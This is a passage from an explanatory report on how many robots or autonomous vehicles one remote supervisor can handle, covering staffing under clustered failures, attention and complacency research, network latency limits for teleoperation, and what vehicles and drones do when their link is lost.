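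At the extreme, a person drives the vehicle for the entire trip. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models trucks driven this way by remote drivers. The drivers can share trucks only because each truck stands still between trips, which frees its driver to take another. Six remote drivers for every ten trucks would cut the labour required by 40%, but the right number depends on how long a queue or how much delay the fleet operator will accept.

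### When many robots need help at once

All the formulas so far assume that robots run into trouble independently of each other. In a real fleet, the robots often run the same software on the same streets in the same weather, so a problem that stops one may stop many others too. A blackout in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's cars in December 2025.

Suppose ten supervisors share 300 robots, and each robot normally needs one minute of help a day. The supervisors are busy about 2% of the time, and almost no robot ever waits. If something makes all 300 robots request help at once, the supervisors can answer ten a minute, so the last robots get their answers after 30 minutes. The low average load doesn't shorten this wait, which depends only on how many robots need help, how many supervisors are on duty and how long each request takes.

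Pooling offers little protection when every robot needs help at once, because it relies on some supervisors being free to help the others. Pooling across cities may still help if the trouble is local. Nickerson and Skiena describe how call centres divert calls during a local emergency to a backup centre in another time zone, where demand is likely to be lower. If 30 people elsewhere joined the ten supervisors, together they would clear the 300 requests in eight minutes. The extra people would need to know the local roads and have the right permissions, and someone would have to pay for their idle time during the rest of the year.

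Goodall applies the same reasoning to an emergency in which the authorities close a city's roads to self-driving cars, so that every car needs a remote driver. About 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston at any moment, almost eight for each of the 19,072 operators he calculated would be enough for the entire country on an ordinary day. Even if all those operators were on duty and spent only five minutes on each car, the last cars would wait 35 minutes.

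#### Staffing for batches of requests

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many people a remote support centre needs when requests arrive in batches. Each batch usually comes from a single car. When the car approaches an uncertain situation, a computer simulates many ways it might develop and sends each to a different person, so that the car has advice ready for whichever one occurs. A single car may need hundreds of people, but each for only about a minute.

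They found that the size of the batches affects staffing more than their frequency does. The Los Angeles area has about twice as much driving as the Minneapolis area, and so about twice as many batches. With batches of 100, covering the busiest hour would take about 2,150 people in Los Angeles and 1,170 in Minneapolis, which is less than double. Doubling the batch size, however, would exactly double the number of people each city needs. They assumed that all vehicles drive themselves and need help as rarely as Waymo's did in 2018, and that the centre may be at full capacity only 0.1% of the time.

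A company that knows only its total number of requests will therefore hire too few people if the requests come in batches. Suppose requests keep 100 people busy on average. If they arrive one at a time, a team of about 130 would be fully occupied only 0.1% of the time. If the same number arrive in groups of ten, the team would need about 170 people to be fully occupied that rarely. Both figures come from an approximation that Daw and colleagues offer as a guide to intuition, and the true number for batches may be higher.

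*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) covers any service that receives requests at or near the same moment, so its analysis also applies to many cars that stop together. This limits the labour that a larger robot fleet can save. When a fleet doubles in size, a pooled team can handle the independent requests with less than twice the staff. But an event that stops every robot now stops twice as many, and the company needs twice the staff to clear them in the same time.

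This is one reason to plan for emergencies separately from the daily ratio of robots to people. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operation* (2025) lists staffing ratios, incident response and operational resilience as three different elements in designing an operations centre for self-driving vehicles.

#### Requests that planners can spread out

Some clusters are predictable. Nickerson and Skiena consider cars that drive themselves except at roundabouts, where one remote operator has to take over. Three cars on the same route could reach three roundabouts at the same moment. If the cars control their own speed, a planner can space them so that no two are in roundabouts at the same time. If traffic can slow one car or speed up another, the spacing fails, and the safe choice is to send the cars through the city one at a time. Cars that can pull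 over before a roundabout avoid the problem because they can wait their turn safely.

Spacing the cars so that they don't need help at the same time adds delay. When 30% of the route needed a remote driver, dividing the total journey time by the time under remote control gave a fan-out of 3.3. In simulations that spaced the cars this way, the effective fan-out was 2.8 when they took different routes and 2.3 when they all followed the same one. The simple formula overestimated fan-out in both cases because it didn't account for when requests would occur.

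The same gap between average load and actual demand affects the estimate in *Reverse to Advance* for ten robot arms sharing one person. Each arm practises a task, such as placing a disk over a rod, then reverses it to reset the scene for the next attempt. If the reset fails, the arm returns to its home position and waits for a person to put things right. The estimate multiplies one arm's share of human attention by ten:

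| Task | Time the arm ran by itself | Time a person spent on recovery | Estimated utilisation with ten arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5% |
| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 22.3% |
| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 30.8% |

If the arms failed at random, these loads would cause little waiting. In the simplest model, even an arm handling test tubes would wait, on average, less than half the time one recovery takes. But the researchers warn that averages do not rule out simultaneous requests. Ten arms that start together and run the same software could well fail at similar times.

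The researchers propose to stagger the arms' practice and training periods and queue any remaining alerts, so that only the arms awaiting help would pause. If the schedule works less well than they hope, the arms will lose some practice time, which is much less serious than a row of stopped cars on a city street.

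## What happens to a supervisor's awareness as robots are added?

Queueing formulas assume that the supervisor learns of a request as soon as the robot makes it. Real supervisors may not notice that a robot needs help, and such lapses caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. Adding robots makes lapses more likely because the supervisor has to divide the same attention among more machines. But supervisors can also stop paying attention when highly automated robots leave them too little to do.

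### Dividing attention

A supervisor has to know where each robot is, what it is doing, what surrounds it and whether it is working properly, as well as how the whole mission is going. Wong and Seet's 2017 review of earlier experiments, *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, concludes that keeping track of all this becomes harder with each added robot.

People watching several robots do not divide their attention evenly. Zhou and colleagues designed Attune, an eye-tracking tool, for jobs such as monitoring sidewalk delivery robots, but tested it with recordings of two indoor robots. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of video from six cameras, three per robot. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person. Viewers concentrated on some of the cameras. They tended to look across at the other robot more often when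 it was handling an object than when it was driving or standing idle.

That habit could cause trouble, because a robot that needs help may well be standing still. One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck, and became interested again when it seemed to discover a new object.

Viewers of the same scenario largely agreed on which actions drew their gaze, with agreement scores of 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score across all three scenarios was only 0.24. Zhou and colleagues want designers to adapt robots' behaviour to each supervisor's habits, but their study cannot show how stable those habits are because each viewer saw a different combination of recordings. The researchers also asked viewers to talk to the robots, and some talked continuously while others spoke only to warn them.

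### Switching between robots

Wong and Seet regard having to catch up repeatedly on what each robot is doing as one of the main differences between supervising several robots and supervising one. They note that when the camera picture jumps from one drone to another, the supervisor can become disoriented and not know where the new drone is or which way it is heading.

Supervisors may also confuse one robot with another. Man and Persson, writing about the remote operation of ships, cite earlier research on "carryover effects", in which an operator attributes information about one vessel to another. An operator who has just checked that one ship has clear water ahead might assume the next one does too.

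Rebuilding awareness can take a long time if the supervisor was not following the vehicle closely. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on hazard detection for autonomous ships, summarises research indicating that people may need more than 20 seconds to take control of a highly automated inland vessel, even in a simplified test. On conventional merchant ships, survey answers suggest that it takes minutes to regain awareness and respond, including the time to walk to the controls. Both figures are for a single vessel, and a supervisor who was busy with another ship would start rebuilding awareness later.

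Switching also makes it easier to miss a change. People often overlook even a large change in a scene if they were looking elsewhere when it happened, which psychologists call change blindness. A supervisor who returns to a camera feed sees only the current picture and has to remember the earlier one to notice what changed.

A change can go unnoticed even when the supervisor knows roughly when to expect it. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six of Wing's drone pilots in a simulator. The pilots knew that a new weather report would appear on their screens within a 20-minute period. The report showed conditions in which they were supposed to pause deliveries. In their first session, four of the six had not paused deliveries about two minutes after the report appeared, and three still had not after more than five minutes. The researchers think these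 pilots had probably not noticed the report.

### Having too little to do

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert while little is happening, tends to decline over time. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, cites a 1950 experiment in which people watched a clock and noted whenever it skipped a second. Their performance dropped sharply after 30 minutes. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) links the widespread view that people supervise automation poorly to highway hypnosis, in which a driver's mind drifts away from the road.

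One theory is that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. If so, a supervisor who has been idle for an hour will have less attention available when something goes wrong. Arholm suggests that too little work may be a bigger concern than too much because it is harder to detect. An underloaded supervisor may seem to be coping well until a robot fails, whereas an overloaded one visibly falls behind.

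Reliable automation brings a related problem, complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right. Arholm describes several experiments on this:

- The more reliable the automation was, the less likely people were to detect its failures.
- People with an automated aid in a simulated flight task did worse overall than people without one, because they trusted it when it was wrong. Their training had warned them not to rely on it completely.
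- In a study of 12 people at simulated ship controls, all but one of those without special training missed an automation failure that set off no alarm.

These results complicate the case for giving each supervisor more robots as the robots improve. A better robot fails less often, but the supervisor is more likely to miss the failures that remain. Extra robots can relieve boredom if they give the supervisor something useful to do, as in Porat and colleagues' trial with two drones, but robots that rarely need intervention mainly add screens to watch.

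Automation can also leave supervisors "out of the loop", no longer following what the robot is doing or why. Wong and Seet describe an experiment in which people supervised two robots. The participants were better at anticipating what would happen next when they drove the robots by remote control than when the robots did more by themselves. So autonomy can free a supervisor to take on more robots but reduce what they know about each one.

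### Having too much to do

Overloaded supervisors may perform worse, or they may change how they work. According to Wong and Seet, some lower their standards and take the first plan that looks good enough. In one experiment, people directing several missiles under time pressure made poorer assignments but still met their objectives. Others drop some of their tasks. That works if they drop the least important ones, but some abandon tasks at random, including vital ones.

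Most of the experiments in Wong and Seet's review measured workload, and some also asked about awareness. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Robots per person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising drones | Up to 4 | Perceived workload rose as drones were added |
| Transporting materials with ground robots | 1, 2 or 4 | Workload was significantly higher with 4 |
| Inspecting areas on a map | 2, 4 or 8 | Workload was significantly higher with 8 |
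| Directing a team of robots | 4 or 8 | People reported more workload and poorer awareness with 8 |

Workload may have little effect on a supervisor's awareness until it passes a critical level, according to a proposal by Mica Endsley that Wong and Seet cite. Beyond that level, the supervisor can take in only part of the important information. This would explain why adding robots sometimes reduces awareness a lot and sometimes hardly changes it. The critical level depends on the job, so a team size that was safe in one experiment may be too large in another.

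### Supervising one ship or several

Some of the clearest evidence about takeovers comes from ships. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues tested 16 experienced navigators and 16 video gamers in a simulator, where they supervised small self-driving passenger ferries crossing a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway (*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, 2024). Some participants had one ferry and fewer than ten other boats to watch, and others had three ferries and 15 other boats.

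In the test scenario, a ferry stopped automatically to let a boat pass but was then in the path of a second boat. The supervisor had to notice, switch to manual control and steer clear. With three ferries, the supervisor also had to work out which one was in danger and bring it up on the main screen. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds before the collision, and the system warned only some of them. The table shows how many took control before the collision.

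| Time available | Ferries | In time, with a warning | In time, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Sixty seconds gave people enough time to find the right ferry and work out what was happening. With 20 seconds, either a missing warning or two extra ferries could leave them too little time, and nobody coped with both. Each percentage is based on only a few trials, so the exact values mean little. The larger group of ferries also came with heavier traffic, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the number of ferries.

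Cheng and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which counted a takeover as adequate only if the person took control in time and both boats were still at a safe distance at that moment. In their statistical model, the chance of meeting this standard is about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds.

The study also tested vigilance by having participants watch for either 5 or 30 minutes before the emergency. The longer wait did not significantly change how quickly people took over. Among those who took over in time, a larger share of the 30-minute group kept a safe distance from both boats afterwards. These results do not fit the idea that boredom simply makes people perform worse, although half an hour may be too short to see much decline.

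Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, also found worse performance with three vessels than with one, and only minor effects of boredom. Their study has the same design, number of participants and four of the same authors, so it is not independent confirmation. In both papers, gamers did about as well as navigators.

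Arholm divided 13 men with some maritime experience into groups that monitored one, three or six ships through four simulated scenarios, three of which included a planned incident. Those with three or six ships reported a higher workload and lower awareness than those with one. The groups were tiny and the control centre's interface was a first version, so the results do not show that one ship is the general limit. But they give little support to an earlier European project's proposal of six ships per operator. According to Arholm, the project's report did not explain how that number was chosen.

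Full-size ships have only begun to provide comparable experience. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly's remote operations centre supervised three vessels at once for the first time. Three is the number of vessels per centre, which may have several people on duty, not per supervisor.

### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from a person's answers, actions or eye movements. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods and their weaknesses.

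A common way to measure a supervisor's awareness is to freeze a simulation and ask the supervisor questions about it, as Xu and colleagues did. Researchers can check the answers against the simulator's records, but they cannot freeze a real fleet in traffic. The questions may also teach supervisors what to watch for during the rest of the test.

Another method is to plant an event, such as a boat on a collision course, and record whether and when the supervisor responds. The event can closely resemble a real emergency, but a slow response may come from clumsy controls or a difficult decision even if the supervisor noticed it immediately. Senaratne and colleagues therefore recommend tasks whose results depend mainly on awareness.

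Eye tracking shows where people look without interrupting them, but not whether they understand what they see. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026), which compares headset and mobile displays, therefore combines eye tracking with questions asked while the task is paused. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) describes an experiment in which a ship's captain monitors replays of four voyages while sensors record his eye movements and heart activity.

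Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness after the task. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used such ratings to test warnings that people could feel as well as see, and found that touch cues raised rated awareness without adding to workload. Ratings are quick to collect, but people cannot take account of something they never noticed, and their memory is unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues replayed recordings to help viewers explain why they had looked away from a robot, one viewer could not tell whether the replay had revived a real memory or created a false one.

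Another measure is awareness latency, Senaratne and colleagues' term for the time between a robot needing help and the supervisor realising it. When no alarm alerts the supervisor, this corresponds to the first part of response lag. An average score for the whole mission would not reveal it.

### When workload ratings and performance differ

A supervisor's rating of their own workload is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied workload ratings and performance in swarms whose size changed, as it might when drones fail or new ones arrive. People watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers then had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

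In the first of two online experiments, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones. Compared with when the size had stayed constant, people rated their workload the same or lower after an increase and the same or higher after a decrease. So 10 drones could seem more demanding to someone who had just watched 12 than to someone who had just watched 8, but accuracy showed no such pattern.

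Another 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that grew or shrank by 4 to 16. Changes of four drones had similar effects on the ratings but did not affect performance. When the size changed by eight or more, the effects on the ratings faded, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases help people adjust gradually to a larger swarm, while some of the strain remains after a small decrease. A large change may make people start afresh. Viewers may instead have based each rating partly on their previous one, which would produce the same pattern after small changes. The effects were modest, and software could normally report a missing drone. Even so, a company that adjusts fleet sizes according to supervisors' ratings should check that performance changes in the same way as the ratings.

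Workload ratings and performance can differ for other reasons. A supervisor may work harder to keep performance up, so the ratings rise long before performance falls. Ratings can also stay low because the supervisor has stopped doing part of the job or failed to notice a problem. Wing's pilots rated their overall workload as low, even though several of them missed the weather change.

### Short tests and full shifts

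Hunt and colleagues' experiments used seven-second clips, Zhou and colleagues' recordings lasted eight minutes, and each session with Wing's pilots lasted an hour. A remote supervisor may work a full shift, day after day, which gives fatigue and boredom much longer to build up. After months of reliable operation, the supervisor may also come to believe that checking is unnecessary.

Experiments also tend to keep people alert. Zhou and colleagues had their viewers talk to the robots to keep the viewers focused. Participants in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and researchers usually stage a problem within the hour. A supervisor whose robots have run for weeks without an emergency has less reason to expect one. Short tests may therefore underestimate how often people miss rare failures.

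Testing students or other novices makes the results less certain, but not always too pessimistic. Professionals know the equipment and should recognise trouble sooner, but Arholm cites a study in which airline pilots were more inclined than students to trust automation that was wrong, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. Tests of working supervisors late in an ordinary shift would help show which effect is stronger.

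### When more robots made no difference

Despite the missed weather reports, Adams and colleagues found no loss of awareness when Wing's pilots supervised more drones. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions in a simulator of the company's delivery service. An average of about 30 drones were in the air at once in the first session, and 76 in the second. Both sessions included the change in the weather and encounters with crewed aircraft.

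The pilots correctly answered about 93% of questions about the situation with fewer drones and 96% with more. A workload estimate based on heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other signals stayed within the normal range. But the researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both sessions, with a workload of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one on a scale where 60 marks overload.

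This is probably because the pilots did not supervise the drones one by one. Software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries, and the pilots' main decision was whether to pause departures. They spent most of their time watching a display of nearby crewed aircraft. An approaching helicopter or a strong wind calls for much the same decision whether 30 or 76 drones are flying.

Other features of the job may matter more than the number of drones. Three of the pilots had their smaller fleet spread over 10 launch sites, and the other three had theirs spread over 24. The pilots with 24 sites used their displays and reference materials almost twice as much, but with so few pilots, personal habits could account for the difference.

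The experiment by Adams and colleagues was too limited to support their claim that it debunks the theory that adding drones harms a pilot's performance. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet second, after they had practised and seen a weather change, and the researchers attribute the higher score with that fleet to learning. The questions the pilots answered were also easy to get right. One asked which crewed aircraft was flying most erratically, and during quiet periods any aircraft on the display counted as correct. The other two asked whether the pilot expected the system's status to change soon, and the answer was usually no. None tested whether the pilots knew the condition of individual drones.

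They may not have needed to know. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked with robots, and argue that the awareness a person needs depends on the robots, the surroundings and the task. Someone supervising a robot that is doing well may need to know very little about it, and too much information can be a burden. Wing's pilots could do most of their job by watching the airspace. The ferry supervisors had to steer a particular boat, sometimes within 20 seconds, so they needed to know where it was and what was approaching it.

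## What changes when the connection is slow or lost?

A remote supervisor sees only what the network delivers. Someone with 20 seconds to steer a ferry clear of another boat loses part of that time if the picture arrives late, and has no chance if it never arrives. Latency also delays the supervisor's commands to the robot.

### Four kinds of bad connection

*Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) lists four problems for remote driving, each with a different effect on the supervisor's screen.

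- With constant latency, the picture is smooth but always out of date by the same amount. The supervisor can learn to allow for it.
- With varying latency, or jitter, the picture hesitates and then jumps forward. The supervisor cannot tell how old it is at any moment. Software can smooth it by holding back the images that arrive early, but this makes the average delay longer.
- With low bandwidth, the network cannot carry enough data for a sharp picture. The video becomes blurred or blocky, and small or distant objects may disappear.
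- With a lost link, no new pictures arrive. The last image may stay on the screen, and a frozen view of an empty street looks much like a live one unless the display shows its age.

A remotely supervised car keeps moving while its video travels to the supervisor. At 30 mph, it covers about 3.4 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. The supervisor's command is also delayed on its way back to the car. On a real wireless network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 100 milliseconds in the other direction. With those delays, a car at 30 mph would travel about 5.4 metres between taking a picture and receiving a command based on it, even if the operator reacted instantly.

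Low bandwidth can also cause delays. In *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sending about 25 megabytes of camera images over a public 5G network took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, while sending a 40-kilobyte message took 80 to 200 milliseconds. The message listed the lane markings, nearby objects and the car's planned path so that software could judge the plan. But it leaves out anything the car failed to recognise, which may be the reason the car needs help.

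### Why delay makes steering unstable

Suppose a car drifts to the right. The remote driver sees the drift late and steers left. For a moment the video still shows the car drifting, so the driver steers further left. By the time the video shows the car back in the middle of the lane, the real car has already crossed to the other side. The driver then overcorrects to the right, and the swings can grow until the car leaves the road.

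In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) measured this effect with software in place of the driver. The software steered a simulated car at about 30 km/h using camera images, and they ran it 30 times at each combination of delays. The table shows the median delays they measured.

| Delay of the picture | Delay of the commands | Runs completed |
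|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | About 10 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | About 10 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | About 10 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | About 10 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% |

Performance declined unevenly as the picture delay increased. The car performed well with a delay of 136 milliseconds but failed half its runs at 211 milliseconds. Slower commands also worsened performance, even when the picture delay did not increase.

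These figures are not limits for human drivers, because the software steered by what the delayed picture showed, whereas a person can anticipate a bend, learn to allow for the delay or slow down. The software was also imprecise, at times straying more than two metres from the reference path even with the shortest delay.

A person can avoid overcorrecting by moving the robot slightly, stopping, and waiting for the picture to show the result before moving it again. This strategy, known as move and wait, is safe but slow. If the command and the returning picture together take half a second, 20 small movements take ten seconds longer. The strategy suits a robot that can stop between movements, but not a car in moving traffic.

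### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

The delay figure people usually cite for remote driving is 300 milliseconds. It comes from a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove with different delays. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in difficult tasks, such as steering between traffic cones, but often coped when the task was simple or slow. A varying delay did not consistently make driving worse.

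Others have since interpreted the 300-millisecond figure differently. In his presentation that year, Neumeier set a maximum of 250 milliseconds and called 300 tolerable. In its letters to the robotaxi companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote that a 300-millisecond delay can reduce driving performance. In a later report, the office wrote that the same delay can make remote driving dangerous. The experiment better supports the letters' wording, because it tested driving in a simulator and could not show how often remote drivers would crash on real roads.

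Later experiments also show that delays of this size matter, but the threshold varies between studies. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car with at least 413 milliseconds between turning the wheel and seeing the effect on screen. The researchers then added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and compressed the video. With the longer added delay, people corrected their steering more often. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the difference could be due to chance.

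Picture quality mattered too. With 300 milliseconds of delay added and moderately compressed video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the speed in the best condition. With heavily compressed video, the researchers could not establish that the speeds were equivalent. A company that tests delay and picture quality separately may therefore miss a bad combination.

How much delay is safe also depends on speed. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested remote driving over 5G and found that the network and the steering system together could delay a steering command by up to 750 milliseconds. The researchers considered the system safe at less than 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, about as far as a car at 30 mph travels in 300. A limit in milliseconds therefore means little without a speed and a definition of what the delay includes, since some experiments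 count only the delay they add and others measure the whole loop from steering wheel to screen.

### Why remote assistance tolerates more delay

Remote assistants do not steer, so they cannot cause the swings that trouble remote drivers, and the vehicle can brake for a pedestrian by itself. A half-second delay will usually not change the right answer when an assistant has to say whether a road is closed. Signals to rovers on Mars can take many minutes to arrive, so controllers leave much more to the machines, sending general instructions that the rovers carry out largely by themselves.

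The American robotaxi and truck companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey reported a wide range of delays. The table gives the one-way delays his office published and converts the longest for each company or group of centres into distance. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – | 2.0 m |
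| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 2.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – | 4.0 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – | – |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The omission matters more for Tesla, because its staff can sometimes drive a car remotely. At the company's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car travels 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds. Tesla says its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

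The senator asked how long it takes for a person to begin helping after a vehicle requests it, and for the vehicle to act after the person's input. Most of the replies gave figures only for signal travel time.

Markey's office argues that Waymo's centres in the Philippines add risk because of their distance. Waymo replies that the layout of the network matters more than distance, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Its centres abroad are still 100 milliseconds slower. This adds little to an answer that takes several seconds, but it is a typical figure, and occasional long delays may still occur.

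According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A single limit would be hard to set because some answers from remote assistants go out of date faster than others. A gap between pedestrians may close within five seconds, while a row of traffic cones will probably still be there.

The information behind an answer also ages while the assistant thinks. Suppose the picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the assistant takes three seconds to choose a path, and the answer takes another 250 milliseconds to return. The car would then act on information that is 3.5 seconds old. A pedestrian can walk about five metres in that time.

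The companies rely on the vehicle to catch such errors. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. Relying on the vehicle should work when a suggested path is blocked, because the car can detect the obstacle, but it works less well when the car has requested help with something it cannot interpret by itself.

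In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped and asked a remote assistant whether a school bus had active signals, according to the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Markey's office asked whether the agent had seen an outdated picture. The NTSB's description does not attribute the error to delay, and the agent was in the United States, so the case is weak evidence against slow connections or overseas staff. But it shows that a car may accept a wrong answer when it cannot check the answer independently, and an old picture could lead to the same mistake.

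### What robots do when the link is lost

A robot needs instructions for a lost link before it sets out. Designers can choose from several responses:

- Continue the task. This avoids disruption if the robot can work safely alone, but nobody can tell it that the situation has changed.
- Hold position. A ground robot can stop and a drone can hover or circle until the link returns. A drone uses up its battery while it waits.
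- Return to base, or to the last place with a connection. The route back has to be clear, and the robot needs enough energy for the trip.
- Land. This ends the flight quickly, but a drone may come down on a road, in water or near people.
- Reach a minimal risk condition. A driverless car usually pulls over and stops, or stops in its lane if it finds nowhere better.

Designers can combine these responses in sequence. A drone might hover for a minute, then return, and land early if its battery runs low. Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. If the limit is too short, every brief dropout stops the robot, but if it is too long, a car under remote control keeps moving with nobody able to steer it. At 30 mph, the car covers more than 13 metres each second.

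Self-driving cars have more time to respond to a lost connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one first if necessary. The company says the cars can operate safely without the link, but that it stops them as a precaution and so that its staff know what the fleet is doing. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

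### When stopping is dangerous

The minimal risk condition rests on the idea that a vehicle is less likely to cause a crash if it slows down or stops. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that this overlooks the people around the vehicle. Stopping makes sense if a sensor fails, but on a narrow street or at the scene of an emergency, others may not be able to get past the stopped vehicle.

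A driverless car can cause harm by stopping in the wrong place, even if it hits nothing. In Austin in 2026, one stopped near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. In 2024, several cars in the same city pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency has reported robotaxis stopping in traffic lanes and holding up buses and trams.

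Tandon and colleagues collected publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong, so they cannot say how often stopping causes harm or prevents a crash. In some of their cases, driving on might have been worse. Most of the failures they list involve how the car understood a situation or planned its response, rather than a lost connection. But a car that stops because it lost its connection can block a street in the same way, and its supervisor cannot tell it to move.

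This weakens one of their proposed remedies, giving cars more guidance from remote staff. That guidance would help a confused car with a working connection, but not one that is cut off. Another proposal is to teach cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters, which could work without a network. Choosing better places to stop would also help. As Markey's office points out, the companies assume in their plans that a car can reach a safe position without human guidance.

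### Drone teams that carry on alone

Armed forces expect an enemy to jam their communications, so they may want drones to continue a mission without a link. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In trials in Arizona in 2018, a human commander gave objectives to a team of up to six real and 24 simulated drones, which faced simulated air defences. When communications were poor or absent, the drones continued to follow the commander's plan. They shared information when they could, divided the work among themselves and responded to unexpected targets.

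The trials showed that a team can continue a mission without live direction, but they could not show that a commander would still have wanted every action. A commander who is cut off cannot respond to new information. If civilians enter the area or a ceasefire begins, for example, the commander cannot call the drones back.

During an outage, the supervisor's authority is limited to what someone programmed beforehand: objectives, boundaries, time limits, forbidden actions and the response to a lost link. In *GURU* (2026), Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues describe software that checks every consequential action against fixed rules before carrying it out. They report using it to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Rules stored on board could still apply without a connection, but the design also relies on a person to approve consequential actions and override the system, which requires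 a working link. Designers therefore face a moral choice about whether a drone that cannot get approval should wait or act.

### One fault, many robots

A network fault rarely affects just one robot. If a mobile phone mast fails, every robot that depends on it loses its link at once. A fault at the control centre can cut off the whole fleet. Robotaxis have already stopped in large groups in San Francisco and Wuhan, and the failure of a shared connection is one way that can happen.

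When the link returns, all the robots may want attention together. How many do depends on what they did in the meantime. Suppose one supervisor has 20 delivery robots, each of which normally needs two minutes of help once an hour, and the link fails for 15 minutes:

- If all 20 robots stop and the supervisor needs a minute to check and release each one, the last robot waits 20 minutes after the link returns. It has then been standing still for 35 minutes.
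- If the robots carry on, only four or five are likely to run into trouble during the outage. The supervisor can deal with them in about nine minutes, but nobody has been watching any of the 20 in the meantime.

Stopping every robot during an outage is more cautious, but it leaves more robots waiting for the supervisor afterwards. The supervisor also has to work out the state of the entire fleet at once, because everything on the screen is out of date.

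If one centre fails, Waymo can automatically move its work to another. Zoox can transfer sessions between centres, bring in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures help when the fault is at the company's end, but a second centre cannot reach cars whose local mobile network has failed. Connecting each car to two networks would give more protection, as long as a single power cut does not disable both.

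Robots that reconnect at the same time can overload the network. Neumeier puts the minimum for remote driving video at 3 megabits per second, so 20 robots that resume video together need at least 60. If they share one mast, they may slow each other down or get too little bandwidth for a clear picture. The robots could instead start by sending short messages giving their position and condition. The supervisor could then open video from those blocking a road before those parked safely.

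## Can one person supervise a swarm of a hundred robots?

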